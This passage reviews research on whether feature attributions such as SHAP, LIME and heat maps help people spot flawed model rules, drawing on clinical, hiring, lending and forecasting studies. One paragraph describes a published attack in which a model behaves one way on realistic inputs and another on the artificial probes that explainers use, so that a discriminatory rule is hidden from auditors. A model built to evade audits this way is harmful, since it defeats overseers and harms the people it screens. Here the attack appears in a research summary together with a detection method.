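A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten small neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tried to infer from attributions whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the input at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and no method did well on images. The networks were small and date from 2022, but the theorem does not depend on a model's age.

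Their alternative is to change the input and watch the output. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to guarantee a good answer for ten inputs at once when little is known about the model. A recruiter's question is usually narrower. One run with a gap of three months instead of fourteen would show whether that change matters.

Scores can also move from one input to another when a company retrains its model. The length of a gap in employment and the months worked in the last five years give largely the same information, so the random numbers that start training may determine which one the model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and order every input without ties. They found unstable rankings in 68% of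 77 public datasets.

Their rankings describe whole models rather than single applicants, but similar changes between models could confuse a recruiter. The gap rule might appear as "length of gap" this year and "months worked" the next, while affecting much the same people. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average is stable, but it may not describe the one model a company uses.

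A developer can also hide a rule on purpose. SHAP and LIME feed a model many altered versions of a case, some of which would never occur in real life. In an attack that Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2020, the model applies one rule to realistic cases and another to cases that look artificial. A résumé screener built this way could penalise employment gaps in every real application while SHAP or LIME attributed its decisions to an irrelevant input.

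Rawal and colleagues repeated this attack on systems that predicted reoffending from race and approved loans by gender. In nine of ten experiments, SHAP or LIME ranked the hidden trait first in at most 5% of explanations. In the tenth, the decoy still came first more often than the hidden trait. Rawal and colleagues' own method ranked the hidden trait first more than 89% of the time in every experiment, and 100% of the time in six. It succeeds because it uses only the system's answers to real cases, which the attack does not change.

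In another experiment, they altered medical data so that age no longer had any statistical connection with diabetes. Their method gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. The near-zero importance is more useful to a scientist studying diabetes. But a reviewer looking for flawed rules would want to know if the model still responded to age, and a method based on prediction could miss that.

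### Cues that nobody suspected

Developers hope that attributions will reveal bad rules they did not know to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers that are now several generations old. A spurious cue predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. They planted three such cues, a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In a set of hand X-rays, they put the tag on those of children who had not reached puberty, and the classifier learned to judge age from the tag.

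When an image contained a visible cue, the attributions highlighted it. The researchers compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the X-ray classifier, where 1 is a perfect match.

But the maps also highlighted the tag in classifiers that did not rely on it, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61. No method reliably revealed the blurred background. On images without the tag or stripes, the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong with the classifier.

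Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating for classifiers with a planted cue was 4. With attributions it was 3, the midpoint, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. The median for a sound classifier with attributions was 4. So attributions produced some doubt about the flawed classifiers but no clear rejection. The median fell below 3 only among people who had been warned and saw a different kind of explanation, which scores human-defined concepts such as "stripes".

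The experiment combined a flawed rule with attributions, but participants had no private information about individual images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods on this task and argues, more optimistically, that some may detect unknown cues.

A rule that relies on employment gaps is easier to spot than one that relies on blurred backgrounds, because the gap is a named feature with its own bar in the chart. The recruiter also reviews marked applicants, so she sees charts for the people the rule affects. A language model that marked down a certain style of writing would be harder to catch, because its word-by-word scores might be spread thinly over the whole résumé, much as a blur is spread over an image.

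### What people conclude from the bars

Even a correct attribution leaves the reader to work out the rule. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, isolated this step by choosing a task where ordinary knowledge was no help. Two hundred people saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line had either a peak or a valley at a random place, and which of the two it had determined its class. A coloured band marked the stretch of the line that mattered but did not indicate that its shape was the reason.

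After twenty practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for twenty more lines. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers varied how accurately the band covered the important stretch.

| Overlap between the band and the important stretch | Predictions that matched the AI's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

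With perfect overlap, participants tended either to do well or to stay near chance. Of the 51 people in that group, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly. When asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of these 23 described the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else, such as the line's overall trend, and 2 described no pattern. Some may have learned the right rule without being able to put it into words.

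People judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 55% overlap, whose predictions were little better than chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect overlap.

The simulated AI had no flawed rule and its answers were always right, so participants had nothing to correct and no private information to use. The study still suggests that the recruiter might learn to predict which applicants the model will mark while misunderstanding why. If she believes the model marks applicants because they stayed only briefly in a job, she has no reason to connect a mark with what an applicant told her about parental leave.

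Charts with named inputs leave less room for that mistake, but readers infer things that the bars do not show. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Everyone could pick out the most important inputs from a chart of SHAP scores, but four also took the bars as a guide to what would happen if an input changed. One said of three inputs with negative bars that "their values were low and we need to increase them". A negative bar reflects a comparison between the applicant's present value and the average case, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it need not indicate how the output responds to a change.

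Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online, about half of whom saw SHAP charts. Some questions could be answered from the chart, such as which two inputs most affected this applicant's score. Others could not, such as whether the score would rise if an input increased, or whether an input was the most important for all applicants. The right response to these was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option on every question. People who saw only the chart and a short note about it got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones.

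The unanswerable questions resemble those a recruiter must settle before she can call a rule flawed. She needs to know whether the model treats every gap this way and whether a shorter gap would also have been marked. If she guesses the answers, she may blame the model for a rule it does not follow, or assume that it allows for parental leave because any sensible recruiter would do so.

Adding more charts did not reliably correct the nine interviewees, who tended to keep their first interpretation and look for confirmation of it. In the online study, a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the chart did help. People who had practised with it recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions in a later test without it. The figure was 65.7% for people whose chatbot also supplied an explanation that did answer the question, so even they answered about a third of the questions that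 the chart could not settle.

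## Whether people recognise a false rule when it is shown

A recruiter may read her chart correctly and still find the rule behind it sensible. The test is easier when any reviewer would reject the rule on hearing it stated. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA. They gave hospital clinicians a model that, among other things, diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

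### A trial with three planted rules

The cases concerned acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep enough oxygen in the blood. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient may have more than one of these, and each needs different treatment.

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states completed an online survey. Each reviewed up to nine vignettes, short case descriptions that included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. In every case, they judged how likely each of the three causes was.

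The first two vignettes had no AI help and set a baseline. In the next six, the clinician also saw a model's estimate for each cause, from a standard model in three vignettes and a biased one in the other three. The trial's registry entry, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists the rules the researchers planted.

| The biased model always rated this as highly likely | In these cases |
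|---|---|
| Heart failure | Body mass index of 30 or more |
| Pneumonia | Age 80 or over |
| COPD | The X-ray had gone through a particular processing filter |

Each clinician encountered only one of these rules, and the estimates for the other two causes came from the standard model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with every estimate and 231 to see the estimates alone.

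The clinicians knew much that the planted rules ignored, since a rule about age leaves out symptoms and laboratory results. This knowledge was private only where the models lacked the same information. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a later experiment on the same three diagnoses, used a model that received X-rays, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics, but not symptoms or examination findings. If the 2023 models had the same inputs, the clinicians had some private information. The trial therefore combines a flawed rule with an attribution, but any private information was spread across several observations, with no single decisive fact like the recruiter's phone call.

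### Heat maps over the bones

The explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's estimate. They are like the recruiter's bar chart, but with scores for regions of an image instead of named inputs.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two explanation maps. The standard model's map has a yellow patch over the patient's lung, while the biased pneumonia model's map highlights the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age and then presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Bones lose density with age, so its map highlighted the skeleton.

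Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a map that marked bones gave clinicians enough reason to discount the model's estimate, even if they did not work out that it was tracking age. Knowing which part of the image matters is one of the two kinds of task knowledge that Chen and colleagues thought could make an attribution useful. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that her team had chosen explanations they considered obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model. "This was surprisingly not the case," she said.

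The COPD rule was probably harder to spot because a filter changes the whole image and corresponds to nothing in the patient's body. Blurred backgrounds are similar, and attributions failed to reveal them in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

### What happened to accuracy

Clinicians made three assessments per vignette, and accuracy here is the share of all those they got right. The table gives the change from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

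| Model | Heat map | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | No | 73.0% | |
| Standard | No | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard | Yes | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | No | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased | Yes | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), about a fifth of the loss, but this could be chance. At the top of the interval, more than a third of the loss would remain, and at the bottom, the maps would have reduced accuracy further. The trial is therefore good evidence that heat maps don't restore all the lost accuracy, but it can't exclude a moderate benefit.

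The maps also added 1.5 points when the model was sound. If they had exposed the planted rules, the gain with the biased model should have been much larger.

Most of the loss without explanations was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged not to have it. Each rule could only push an estimate towards "present", so clinicians who trusted the model diagnosed diseases that their patients did not have. In the bone example above, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

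One possible reason is that many of them did not know a model could be biased. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and that only 31.6% had used clinical decision-support tools before. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, the researchers suggested that limited knowledge of AI might have kept clinicians from detecting the biased advice. If so, they may have taken a map that highlighted the spine as a sign of sophisticated software, or as noise.

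### Objections to the trial

Heat maps are a poor format for helping people recognise a false rule, because they show which part of an image influenced the model but not which feature of that part mattered. The wavy-line experiment by Baer and colleagues had the same problem. The judgement in the title of Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* is about heat maps for medical images. A chart with a bar labelled "age 83" would have identified the offending input. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a chart, so their result does not show that explanations naming the input would also fail.

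However, the maps in the trial were easier to fault than most real ones because they highlighted the wrong organs altogether. A real flawed model is likely to rely partly on the lungs and partly on other areas. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, and the participants were the kind of clinicians who would do so. The Hospitalist lists as a limitation that the trial recruited people who make treatment decisions, and that other clinicians might understand the maps better. Radiologists are the obvious candidates because they read X-rays all day.

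The online vignettes also differed from work on a hospital ward in that the participants were young (the median age was 34) and no patient suffered if they were wrong. Doctors on a ward may catch more errors, because they can go back to the bedside, order another test, or see how the patient responds to treatment. They also get more than three chances to notice what a model does with 80-year-olds. In JAMA's accompanying editorial, Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues thought that clinicians would do worse in real conditions because they are short of time. Both effects are plausible, and a vignette study cannot show which is larger.

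A third criticism comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which found better results with heat maps. The paper discusses an earlier study whose design and 1.5-point gain match those of the JAMA trial. It argues that participants in that study saw biased explanations as well as real ones, which may have lowered their trust and shrunk the benefit. This could explain the small gain with the standard model, but it does little to explain the result with the biased model, where lower trust should have helped. Reviewers also see a mixture of sound and unsound outputs whenever a rule is wrong only for some cases.

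The models in the trial date from 2022, but the failure was in how people used the maps, and better models would not obviously change that. In the 2025 experiment, with 259 clinicians, the researchers withheld some doubtful predictions that they expected to do harm, rather than explaining them. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, which a hospital could not do.

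### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021) asked people recruited online to estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. The screen showed the model's whole formula, so participants did not have to interpret a picture as the clinicians did.

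Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Two groups worked with a model that used only size and bathrooms, and two with a model that used all eight facts. For each model, one group saw the formula and the other saw only the predicted price. The fifth group had no model. The researchers constrained the two models to give the same prices, so that only the presentation differed.

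The formula was linear, so it added a fixed amount for each bathroom whatever the size of the apartment. That works for ordinary apartments, but the formula is flawed, because the model priced a 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who worked with the two-feature model saw six facts that it lacked, but this apartment was unusual because of its size and number of bathrooms, both of which the model used.

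Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time, and then judged twelve more, the last two of which were unusual. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own price. The researchers counted a price further from the model's inflated one as a better correction, whether or not the participant understood the mistake.

People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing the model's output, but they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped. On the odd apartments, people who saw a formula corrected the model less than people who saw only a price. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to US medians.

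Two further experiments, which brought the total to 3,800 people, suggest why. In the third, participants estimated the price themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer did any harm. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that flagged the odd apartments as possible outliers, and the formula hampered correction only among those who did not see it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula overloaded people, who then failed to notice that the apartment was strange.

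This failure differs from the clinicians'. A participant could have fully understood the formula without thinking about three bathrooms in a small apartment. The recruiter likewise has to divide her attention between the bar chart, the rest of the file and what she remembers of the phone call. The formula is similar to a feature attribution, since multiplying each coefficient by the apartment's value for that feature gives the feature's contribution, but the participants had to do the multiplying themselves.

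### Gendered words in a biography

People may have trusted the apartment formula because it looked reasonable. In *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) showed people a rule that looked bad. They gave 600 online participants short biographies, each with a model's recommendation, and asked them to decide whether each one belonged to a professor or a teacher.

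One group saw recommendations from a model that relied on relevant words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and another saw recommendations from a model that relied on words associated with gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife". For both groups, LIME highlighted the words that mattered most. A third group saw recommendations without highlights. All three groups read the same fourteen biographies and received the same recommendations, eight of which were right. The six errors followed gender stereotypes, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

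| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 59.5% |
| Relevant words highlighted | 56.9% |
| Gendered words highlighted | 58.0% |

The differences are not statistically significant. Somebody who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%, so the reviewers added almost nothing in any group.

Participants noticed the gendered words. On a scale from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fair), they rated the model that used them 2.54 and the other model 3.53. They also overrode the model that used them more often, but they did so when it was right as well as when it was wrong, so the explanation did not make them better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Across the groups that saw highlights, people who rated the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and people who rated it most fair overrode 31%.

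The extra overrides did narrow the gap in errors between men and women. Without highlights, people misclassified female professors as teachers more often than male professors, by 19.3 percentage points. With gendered words highlighted, the difference fell to 9.7 points, mostly because people made different mistakes, such as calling more male professors teachers, rather than fewer mistakes. Highlighting the relevant words widened the gap because people trusted those recommendations more.

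So people can recognise a bad rule and still be unable to correct its mistakes. Knowing that a model relies on "she" is a reason to distrust it in general, but some of the women it labels as teachers are teachers, so a reviewer needs evidence about each person to tell which labels are wrong. In this experiment, that evidence was in the biography, which both the participants and the model could read, and the participants were not especially good at reading it. The experiment included a flawed rule and a feature attribution, but participants had no information that the model lacked.

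### A women's college as a proxy

It is easy to see that the word "wife" is about gender, but harder to see that a rule about employment gaps falls mainly on mothers. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared an obvious bias with a disguised one.

In one study, 350 online participants judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender and university. They arranged the data so that 40% of women and 60% of men had repaid on time, and some of the universities were women's colleges. Some participants saw a model that used gender directly, and others saw one that used university as a proxy for gender.

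In the first ten applications, both models predicted on-time repayment for two of five women and three of five men. The women's rate was two thirds of the men's, below the 80% threshold for evidence of adverse impact in US anti-discrimination law. Of the participants, 206 also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had pushed the prediction up or down, much like the recruiter's.

Compared with people who saw no chart, people were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart included a bar for gender, but not when it included a bar for the university. Both charts lowered the share of women that people accepted, making their decisions less equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions rather than challenge them.

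Accuracy also rose, but that was because gender predicted repayment in the data. Although the researchers judged decisions by whether they treated people equally, a participant who cared only about accuracy had no reason to resist the model.

After the first ten applications, the researchers told participants that the model had failed the 80% test. Some of those in the university groups also learned how strongly each college was associated with women. The effect depended on whether people had a chart:

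- Without a chart, people who learned both facts were more likely to call the model unfair, but they did not decide any more equally.
- With a chart, people in the university groups recognised the unfairness and also accepted more women.

Goyal and colleagues think that people without a chart knew something was wrong but not which predictions to overturn. The chart showed them which, once the disclosure had told them what to look for. Neither the chart nor the disclosure was enough by itself. In the recruiter's case, the bar for the gap corresponds to the university in the experiment, and she has to know for herself that parents returning from leave are among the people with gaps. Participants in the experiment had no private information about individual applicants, and the models were simple ones trained for the study.

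### Where heat maps helped

The most favourable results come from a factory. In 2021, Senoner and colleagues asked 48 Siemens workers in Switzerland to inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. Every worker saw a reference image of a faultless board and the model's quality score for each photograph. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of where the model detected possible defects. In 2024, the researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

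Both experiments measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty cases and the share of sound cases that a person judged correctly. Heat maps raised average balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% among factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% among radiologists, without slowing them down. The models alone scored 95.6% and 82.2%, slightly below people with heat maps and above people without them in both experiments.

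The overrides tell a more mixed story.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers' catch rate | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Factory workers' wrongful override rate | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Radiologists' catch rate | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Radiologists' wrongful override rate | 27.6% | 17.9% |

Factory workers with heat maps caught more of the model's errors and reversed fewer of its correct judgements. Radiologists with heat maps also reversed fewer correct judgements, but they caught fewer errors. They did better overall because they agreed with the model more often and it was usually right. If the model had contained a rule that was wrong for many patients, the same increase in agreement would have made the radiologists' performance worse.

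All four catch rates are also based on very few errors. The models' published scores imply that each model was wrong on only five images, with three false alarms and two missed defects or lesions. A different set of five could easily have given other results. Plain accuracy also makes the radiologists look worse than balanced accuracy does. The model alone was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, while the override rates imply that radiologists were right on about 35 without heat maps and 39 with them. They flagged many healthy patients because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

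The factory maps may have worked so well because workers could check them. When a map marked one corner of a circuit board, a worker could compare that part of the photograph with the reference image and see whether a component was missing. Expert knowledge seems to have mattered less than Senoner and colleagues expected. When they repeated the task with online workers who had no factory experience, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the Siemens staff.

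The recruiter cannot check her chart in this way. The bar for the gap points her to the dates on the form, which are correct. The mistake is in what the model inferred from them, and the form has nothing she can check that inference against. Neither of Senoner and colleagues' experiments included a planted rule or private information. Their models made occasional errors, and in the factory dust or changes in the light cause some such errors.

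Smaller pieces of favourable evidence have similar limits. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, lay readers of radiology reports who would have been wrong unaided reached the right answer after seeing explanations of predictions that were also wrong. The recruiter needs to make this kind of correction, and the result suggests that an explanation can prompt people to reconsider their own view as well as the model's. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so it provides no evidence on whether people catch errors.

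### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

A feature attribution leaves the reader to judge whether the model is biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) instead gave people a chart showing how far a model favoured one ethnic group over another and how much each feature contributed to that bias.

Forty-eight US adults without legal training decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from real criminal records. The researchers adjusted the profiles so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a fairness chart. The recommendations did not come from a real model. The researchers balanced them to be right half of the time and used a random-number generator to produce the charts, so there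 was no real rule to discover. Participants also had no private information.

Participants' accuracy was 60.2% alone, 59.4% with recommendations, and 59.8% with both recommendations and charts. These differences were not significant. Automation bias, measured as the share of recommendations that participants accepted, was 58.9% without charts and 56.6% with them, which was also not a significant difference (p = 0.305). Decisions to deny parole were more often correct with charts, as 62.8% of the candidates denied had reoffended, compared with 53.5% with recommendations alone. Participants found the system harder to use with charts, rating its usability 65 out of 100, compared with 73 without them.

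The main claim concerns fairness. For each participant, the researchers calculated the size of the accuracy gap between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, regardless of which group was judged more accurately. Both gaps shrank when participants had charts. However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and a gap calculated from fewer decisions tends to be larger by chance. The last column of the table shows the average gap to expect from someone who is right 60% of the time for every group.

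| Condition | Decisions | Race gap | Sex gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

The observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the rate that chance gaps would. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but this calculation suggests that the unequal numbers could explain the whole improvement in these two gaps. Repeating the study with equal numbers would easily settle the question. Until then, the study is weak evidence that fairness charts make people fairer, and no evidence that they make people less inclined to accept a model's advice.

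### Explanations compared with predictions alone

Reviews that pool many experiments have mostly found that explanations add little to a prediction. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an earlier meta-study in which explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. In medical imaging, the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

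In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a larger meta-analysis, covering 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

Pooled results like these are weak evidence about whether explanations help people catch flawed rules. In most of the experiments described above, the model is usually right, so an explanation that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy even if it also makes them miss errors, as it did with the radiologists. An average can also hide opposite effects, such as a gain among factory workers and a loss among people pricing unusual apartments.

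Vaccaro and colleagues also found that, on average, working together led to gains when people were better at the task than the AI and to losses when the AI was better. The model may well be more accurate than the recruiter across all applicants, but she is probably the better judge of the few whose reasons for a gap she has heard on the phone.

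## Setting private knowledge against the model's advice

In most of the experiments on false rules, people and the model judged the same evidence. The recruiter, however, knows from a phone call the reason for one applicant's gap. To use this knowledge well, she has to override the model when the call bears on the case and follow the model when it doesn't. Several research teams have tested this skill by giving people a fact and withholding it from the model.

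### One weight for every case

Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas next week, while the manager expects to sell 150. Many people in her position compromise. If she weights her own forecast at 0.3 and the algorithm's at 0.7, her final forecast is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 150 = 115.

The accuracy of that answer depends on why she expected 150. She may know that a nearby school has ordered fifty umbrellas, and the algorithm has no data on the order. Sales will then be 150, and her answer is 35 too low. Or she may have raised her estimate because of a rainy forecast that the algorithm already uses. Sales will then be 100, and her answer is 15 too high.

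| Weight on her own view | Her answer | Miss if sales are 150 | Miss if sales are 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 115 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 150 | 0 | 50 |

The two misses add up to 50 in every row, so changing how much she trusts the algorithm only moves error from one kind of week to the other. To avoid both misses, she has to give her own view full weight in the week of the school's order and none in the week of the rain, which no constant weight can do. If the penalty for a miss grows with its square, and she has a real private fact in three weeks out of ten, the best constant weight on her own view is 0.3. She would then miss by 35 in those three weeks and by 15 in the other seven.

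Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) use the term "naïve advice weighting" for people's tendency to average their own forecast with an algorithm's at a constant weight, whether or not their private information is valuable. In the first experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, online participants tended to do this when they forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They stayed too close to the algorithm when their private information was valuable and strayed too far from it when it wasn't, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

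In the terms used for the recruiter, people who do this have both a low catch rate and a high wrongful override rate, so their problem is not simply too much or too little trust. Warning them not to trust the algorithm would raise their catch rate, but it would also raise their wrongful override rate.

If the recruiter averages her own estimate with the model's, the applicant can stay marked as dismissed. The model put the probability of a dismissal at 81%. If the recruiter puts it at 5% because she knows about the leave, and gives her estimate a weight of 0.3, the average is 58% and she lets the mark stand. She would need a weight above about 0.41 to get below 50%. If she used that weight for everyone, she would also reverse marks for applicants about whom she has only a hunch.

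### Naming the algorithm's inputs

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried feature transparency, a list of the algorithm's inputs without their weights. Prediction error fell by 25%.

The shop example shows why a bare list of inputs could help so much. If the manager reads that the algorithm uses weather forecasts and past sales, she can drop her adjustment for rain and keep the one for the school's order. She only has to tell which of her reasons the algorithm already covers, and she can do that without understanding how it works.

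The third experiment included an intervention meant to stop people from weighing two forecasts against each other and have them depart from the algorithm's forecast only because of their private information. In the shop, the manager would start from 100 and ask how many sales the school's order adds. The intervention cut prediction error by 34%. The researchers describe this as a further improvement, although the two reductions come from separate experiments.

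Ibrahim, Kim and Tong had already proposed asking for this adjustment directly. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, they study algorithms that take a human judgement as an input. They compare asking people for their own forecast with asking them how far the algorithm's forecast should move to account for information that only they have. They prove that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions because human judgement contains random error.

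In a simplified version of the argument, the manager's full forecast includes her errors about the weather and the season, which the algorithm handles better, as well as her errors about the school's order. Suppose these two groups of errors are independent, with standard deviations of 20 and 10 umbrellas. The error in her full forecast then has a standard deviation of about 22 (the square root of 400 + 100), compared with 10 when she estimates only the adjustment.

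The demand experiments gave people private information, but the algorithm had no planted flawed rule and the display had no feature attribution. The algorithm was wrong because it lacked information. For the recruiter, a similar notice would read "This system uses employment dates. It does not receive reasons for gaps." She would learn that the system lacks what she heard on her phone call, but not whether the gap led to this mark.

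### Reminders about missing facts

A notice helps only if it tells people something they would not have worked out themselves. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) tested notices in a setting where people could work out much on their own.

The researchers asked 664 US adults to predict what houses in an unnamed town had sold for. Everyone saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a linear model that used only five of them. The researchers had withheld the rating of material and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating from the model, which lowered its accuracy from 80.6% to 69.8%.

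One group received no notice about this. Another read a notice at the start that listed the three facts. A third read the same notice and also saw the three facts highlighted for every house, with a reminder that the model did not have them. All three groups practised on twelve houses, learning the true price after each, and then priced twelve more without feedback.

The houses were chosen so that the missing facts would have raised the model's price for half of them and lowered it for the other half, so nobody could do well just by always going higher than the model. The recruiter's task lacks this safeguard when most of the marks are wrong.

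Constant reminders changed how people arrived at their prices. The researchers used an equation to estimate each group's answers from the model's prediction and the three missing facts. The equation's average squared error was almost halved in the group with constant reminders. That change came from people who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. Without the reminders, they relied less on the model and more on their own reading of the house.

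Two experienced participants responded differently to being told that the model lacked some information. One, who had read only the initial notice, wrote that the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", especially since information was missing. Another, who saw constant reminders, "assumed the model is taking an average stance" on the missing facts and then moved the price up or down from there. This second participant chose to do what Balakrishnan and colleagues' third intervention tried to teach.

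Accuracy did not improve significantly. The table shows how much closer to the true price people came, on average, than the model did.

| Group | Average improvement on the model |
|---|---|
| No notice | $17,466 |
| Notice at the start | $15,560 |
| Notice at the start and constant reminders | $20,226 |

The notice at the start made predictions worse among people with less experience. Holstein and colleagues think it made these people aware that something was missing without helping them use it, so they adjusted their predictions in the wrong places. The constant reminders seem to have prevented this harm.

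Notices could help little because even people who received none had learned to use the bathrooms and the material rating. They had feedback on twelve houses and only eight facts to consider. Across the three groups, 80% of participants mentioned at least one of the missing facts when they described their method. One person without a notice also compromised, finding the model sometimes exact and sometimes far off, and "used it as sort of a middle ground".

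A recruiter usually works with a longer file and poorer feedback than the people who priced houses in the experiment. She seldom learns whether an applicant she rejected had really lost a job, so she has little chance of discovering by trial and error what the system lacks. Notices could be more useful to her than they were to the people pricing houses, though the experiment can't show that.

The heating could mislead people in a different way. On its own it was a strong predictor of price, but adding it to the model would have raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, compared with 6.2 for the material rating and 4.6 for the bathrooms, because the model's other inputs already carried most of the same information. A fact can therefore be absent from a model's inputs and still be reflected in its output, and a person who adjusts fully for such a fact counts it twice. During practice, the less experienced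 people who had received notices tried to use the heating, but they stopped in the test, presumably because they had learned from the feedback that it didn't help.

This mistake is less likely with the parental leave. A model without a field for reasons might infer a little about leave from an applicant's age or occupation, but not much about any one person. Recruiters who adjust for a general impression, such as "she seems committed", are more likely to repeat what the model has already inferred from the applicant's job history.

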